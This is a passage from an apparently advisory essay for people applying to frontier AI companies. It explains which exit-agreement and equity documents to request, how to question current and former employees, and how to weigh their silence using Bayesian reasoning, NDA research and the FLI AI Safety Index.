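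The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in late August.

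Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December there were three serious bills to regulate frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Applicants should check what became of the defence bill amendment before relying on it. Even if Congress passes it, the amendment would protect reports of specific dangers, not opinions such as "I think this company is reckless".

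### What to request before signing

In 2023, an applicant to OpenAI could have asked a dozen current employees about exit terms and learned nothing, because many of them had never seen the release. Former employees had seen it but couldn't mention it. The one visible clue was the line in the joining papers about signing a general release. The OpenAI case therefore suggests asking for the full text of these documents, in writing, while the offer is still open:

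- The equity plan, along with any incorporation papers or other agreements it refers to. The applicant should look for conditions on keeping vested equity, for any power to cancel it after a dismissal, and for who decides which former employees can sell.
- The template for the separation agreement, including any general release. It should show how many days people get to sign, what they receive in return, whether it bans criticism, and whether they can tell anyone about it.
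- The non-compete, non-solicitation and confidentiality terms. The main points are how long each lasts, whether the company pays people during a non-compete, which country's or state's law applies, and whether there is an exception for reports to officials.
- The whistleblowing policy. It should name who receives reports, say whether contractors can use it, and make clear that employees can go to a regulator without telling the company first.

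If a recruiter says that the company writes each separation agreement individually, the applicant can ask for the offer letter to state that keeping vested equity won't depend on signing anything at departure, and that the company won't exclude people from equity sales for refusing to sign or for criticising it. An employment lawyer can read all the documents in a few hours, which costs very little compared with $2 million of equity.

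Templates don't show how a company behaves when someone leaves on bad terms. For that, the applicant needs to ask people who have left, preferably within the past year and including someone who resigned over a disagreement:

- What did the company first show you on your last day, or after it?
- How long did you have to sign, and what happened if you asked for more time?
- Did anyone mention your equity when you hesitated?
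- Have you been able to sell since you left, on the same terms as current staff?
- Did the company change anything when you or your lawyer objected?
- Are you free to tell me whether you signed a non-disparagement agreement, and was it mutual?

It makes sense to ask the last question first. A former employee who is still bound by exit terms may be unable to answer it, and the applicant should then not press them on the other questions.

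## How far the answers can be trusted

An applicant can ask honest people good questions and still get the wrong idea about the company. The people who know about the worst problems may have left or may be unable to talk, and those who do talk may all be repeating one colleague's story. Most of these errors bias the answers in a predictable direction, so an applicant can allow for them and often reduce them by asking someone else.

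### Who is available to ask

Current employees chose to join and to stay. Suppose ten people join a safety team and six leave within two years because managers ignore their work. The four who remain are probably those who minded least, or whose projects went well. An applicant who interviews all four will hear that the team is in good shape. The applicant would learn more by asking how many people have left the team since it began, and then talking to two or three of them.

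Staying at a company may also change what people think of it. In the 2024 argument over 80,000 Hours' job board, a critic of OpenAI described a friend who had worked there. The friend had thought carefully about the job and decided it was good alignment work. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. This is only a second-hand anecdote, and news about the company may have changed the friend's mind as much as leaving did. Still, it is a reason to ask former employees what they believed about the company while they worked there and no longer believe. Current employees can be asked which criticism of the company they find most convincing. Someone who can't think of one is probably not a reliable source on its faults.

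Former employees can make a company sound worse than it is. Those who resigned in protest may be more willing to talk to a stranger than those who left for a shorter commute. An aggrieved person's account can still be true, and the cause of the grievance may be what the applicant wants to know about. But an angry person may leave out the times when managers listened, and an older account may be out of date. The applicant can ask a current employee whether the same thing could happen now.

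Both current and former employees may own equity in the company. Someone with most of their savings in it would rather believe it is well run. This is more likely to bias their answers than a deliberate attempt to protect their money, which few people will make because one private conversation won't change what the company is worth. Getting rid of equity can be hard even for people who want to avoid the conflict. Beth Barnes of METR, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* that she sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but chances to sell were rare and OpenAI did not let her donate the equity. An applicant can ask whether the person they are talking to owns equity in the company or a competitor, and give extra weight to anything that person says against their own interest.

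### What insiders can't say

Barnes, a commenter who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, put confidentiality first among the reasons for keeping quiet. She reasoned that confidentiality already covers anything a person saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement term further restricts only criticism based on public information. If she is right, a company that releases former staff from that term frees them to make only the criticisms a well-read outsider could already make, while the most telling facts, such as how close a model came to failing a test, stay secret.

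She also described pressure that doesn't come from a contract. A lab can become less willing to collaborate on research with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. This can affect people who left years ago if their current job depends on the lab's goodwill. Some researchers also keep quiet because they want a reputation as neutral experts.

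An applicant can't remove these pressures but can avoid adding to them. It is best to start by saying that they don't want confidential information and that "I can't answer that" is a good reply. Pressing further could get the other person fired, and would give them good reason to doubt the applicant's discretion. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because confidentiality may require silence about a launch that managers delayed for safety as well as one they rushed.

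Applicants also need to protect the people they talk to. They should leave names out of their notes and not tell a recruiter anything that only three people could have known. It's better not to use work email for the conversation.

Barnes liked a proposal for labs to mark particular public statements and let employees attach anonymous caveats that everyone could read. She thought it would suit promises to halt development at a given capability level. Even if no lab adopts the scheme, an applicant can borrow from it by showing an insider one sentence from the company's published safety policy and asking whether the insider would be comfortable signing it.

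### How much to read into a lack of criticism

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether an informant is free to speak. An applicant thinks it 50% likely that a company's safety staff lack influence. A former employee who is free to speak would have a 60% chance of criticising the company for this if the staff do lack influence, and a 20% chance if they don't, since some people will complain anyway. A former employee bound by an exit agreement would criticise only a tenth as often, which makes the chances 6% and 2%.

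The applicant speaks to one former employee who is free to criticize the company but has no criticism to make. The chance of that was 0.4 if safety staff lack influence and 0.8 if they have it. The applicant started at even odds, so the probability that safety staff lack influence falls from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If the former employee is bound not to criticize the company, the chances are 0.94 and 0.98, and the probability barely changes, from 50% to 49%.

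With five independent leavers, the applicant raises each chance to the fifth power before doing the sum. The table gives the probability that safety staff lack influence when nobody has criticised the company. In the last row, each leaver is equally likely to be free or bound, and the applicant doesn't know which.

| Former employees asked | After one | After five independent people |
|---|---|---|
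| Free to speak | 33% | 3% |
| Bound | 49% | 45% |
| Could be either | 43% | 19% |

This is why it helps to ask people first whether they are free to answer. When leavers don't criticise the company, one known to be free provides more evidence than two whose position is unclear. If a leaver criticises the company, however, the probability rises to 75% whether they were free or bound by an agreement, because in this example the agreement makes criticism rarer but no less reliable.

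The 3% is far too low for real informants, because they aren't independent. An applicant usually finds the second through the first, and the two may have sat on the same team, left in the same month and discussed the company since. In the extreme case, five friends share a single opinion and count as one person, which leaves the probability at 33%. Even if there is only a 50% chance that they are repeating one opinion, and they are otherwise independent, five uncritical friends lower the probability only to 27%.

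People who have never met can also share a mistake if they all got it from the same source. In July 2023, for example, most OpenAI staff probably knew only what the company had announced about the superalignment team's computing power.

Asking several unconnected people about the same event is better than asking one circle of friends about the company in general. They might come from different teams or have left in different years, and at least one should be someone the applicant found without an introduction. Each can say whether they saw the event or only heard about it. The applicant shouldn't tell anyone what the others said until that person has finished their own account.

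### The attempt to list who was free to speak

*Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, published at the end of May 2024, was an attempt to find out which former employees could talk. It came with a list of former staff, over 500 of whom might have signed OpenAI's exit agreement. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them, and seven had said the terms didn't apply to them.

The name comes from the "warrant canary", a public statement by a company that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If the company later receives one, it takes the statement down, and readers can infer why. OpenAI's former staff had made no such statement in advance, so the idea was that if Bob and Joe announced they were free to criticise the company, people would notice that Alice hadn't. The main concern in the post was people who had gone on to test AI models or work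 on AI policy, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest.

Several former employees replied, and some of the replies showed how easily one can misread silence. The post had originally named Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot among the people who might be bound, but all three said they had never signed. Before Irving replied, one participant had taken his public criticism of Altman during the board crisis as a sign that he was free, while another pointed out that he might be bound and carefully saying as much as he dared.

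Jacob Hilton, another former employee, disputed the reasoning as well as the names. He thought people in policy and testing might ordinarily avoid attacking a particular lab so as not to look partisan, and that people OpenAI had released from their agreements might still worry about the law, dislike controversy or have nothing bad to say. He wanted positive evidence before anyone accused them of a breach of trust, such as a bland statement about OpenAI from someone who turned out to have known something damaging. He also disclosed that he still had a financial interest in the company and had been under one of the agreements until recently.

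His opponents answered that outsiders could almost never get such evidence, because a person keeping a promise of silence looks the same as a person with no complaints. Piper, who had broken the original story, sided with him. About half a dozen former employees had spoken to her before the releases, and all of them had since told her they were free. She wasn't surprised that few had announced it.

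Hilton and Piper have the stronger argument about individuals, because one person's silence is weak evidence that they are bound. If half of a group are bound and never speak, and 90% of the free half also say nothing in public, someone's silence raises the probability that they are bound from 50% to only 53%. Hilton and Piper's opponents are right that silence isn't reassuring either. An applicant has an advantage over both sides because they can ask the person privately.

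### Evidence from employer reviews

Nobody seems to have studied whether applicants who question insiders end up in better jobs. In related work, economists have measured how much more employees reveal when secrecy agreements are weakened.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studies laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020. These laws stopped employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement terms to hide unlawful conduct at work, although New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. The paper uses nearly four million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate employers anonymously.

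The same states were also changing other rules about harassment, so comparing reviews before and after the laws wouldn't have been enough. The economists also compared industries where secrecy agreements were common with industries where they were rarer (the share of workers under one ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services). They then checked the result against states without such a law. If the agreements had been holding back criticism, ratings should have fallen most in the industries that used them most, and only in the three states with new laws.

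That is roughly what happened. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the figures from the version since published in a scientific journal. Average ratings fell by about 6%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Ratings fell mainly at employers whose ratings were already low, so the silence had inflated the worse employers' ratings most.

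The effects are real but modest. In the 2022 version, ratings fell by about 5%, or roughly a sixth of a star out of five, and only about 2% of reviews mentioned harassment. The lower ratings look like the result of franker reviews, since the workplaces probably didn't get worse. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited nondisclosure agreements.

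How far this carries over to a frontier AI company is less clear. The laws protected people who described unlawful conduct, but ignoring a safety team is usually lawful. Anonymity already gives Glassdoor reviewers some protection, so the agreements may suppress more when people have to speak under their own names. OpenAI's agreement also put far more money at stake than an ordinary one. But Sockin and colleagues note that people who hear about an employer through personal contacts may largely escape the problem. The effect probably runs in the same direction at a frontier AI company, but the 6% figure is not a reliable estimate for a conversation with a former OpenAI researcher.

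The reviews also show why informants are worth protecting. *What's the Inside Scoop?* (Sockin and Sojourner, 2020) found that jobseekers rated negative reviews as more helpful, but that such reviews were scarce and their writers more often hid who they were. A review is less useful when its writer hides their job title, because readers can't tell whether a complaint about management comes from an engineer or a receptionist. After the new laws, critical reviewers became about 20% less likely to conceal their job titles. A private conversation largely avoids this trade-off, because the applicant can know who is speaking without anyone else knowing.

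### Comparing the answers with public ratings

Public ratings are a useful check on interviews because they have different weaknesses. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. For governance and accountability, which includes the treatment of whistleblowers, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. In early December, the institute still presented this summer edition as its latest.

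A panel can compare companies against a common standard, which an employee who has worked at only one of them can't. It can also notice when a company's conduct doesn't match its policy. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the index criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which an applicant who had asked Meta only for the policy would have missed.

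But the grades describe whole companies, and an applicant is joining one team. They also predate the resignations of Robinson and Coxon in the autumn. Some of the indicators measure openness or agreement more than safety. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The questionnaire included 16 questions on whistleblowing, but the companies answered them, not their staff. Applicants would learn much more from an anonymous survey that put the same questions to safety staff at every lab.

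The index is most useful as a source of questions. According to its recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, so an applicant there can ask whether they ever have. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement, but a senior employee may know. The index also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so anyone offered a safety job there should ask to meet the team.

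Applicants should check the date on any other scorecard they find. AI Lab Watch, which tracked what the labs were doing about safety, is still online, but its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, stopped maintaining it in September 2025. It is missing more than a year of changes.

Good grades can also affect how people interpret insiders' silence. *When Public Signals Backfire* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants disclosed less of what they knew when a public signal was favourable, and the people they were informing took silence as better news. The signal could leave those people knowing less than they would have without it. Similarly, an applicant who has seen the index may find an employee's silence reassuring at Anthropic and alarming at xAI. Asking both employees the same questions is safer.
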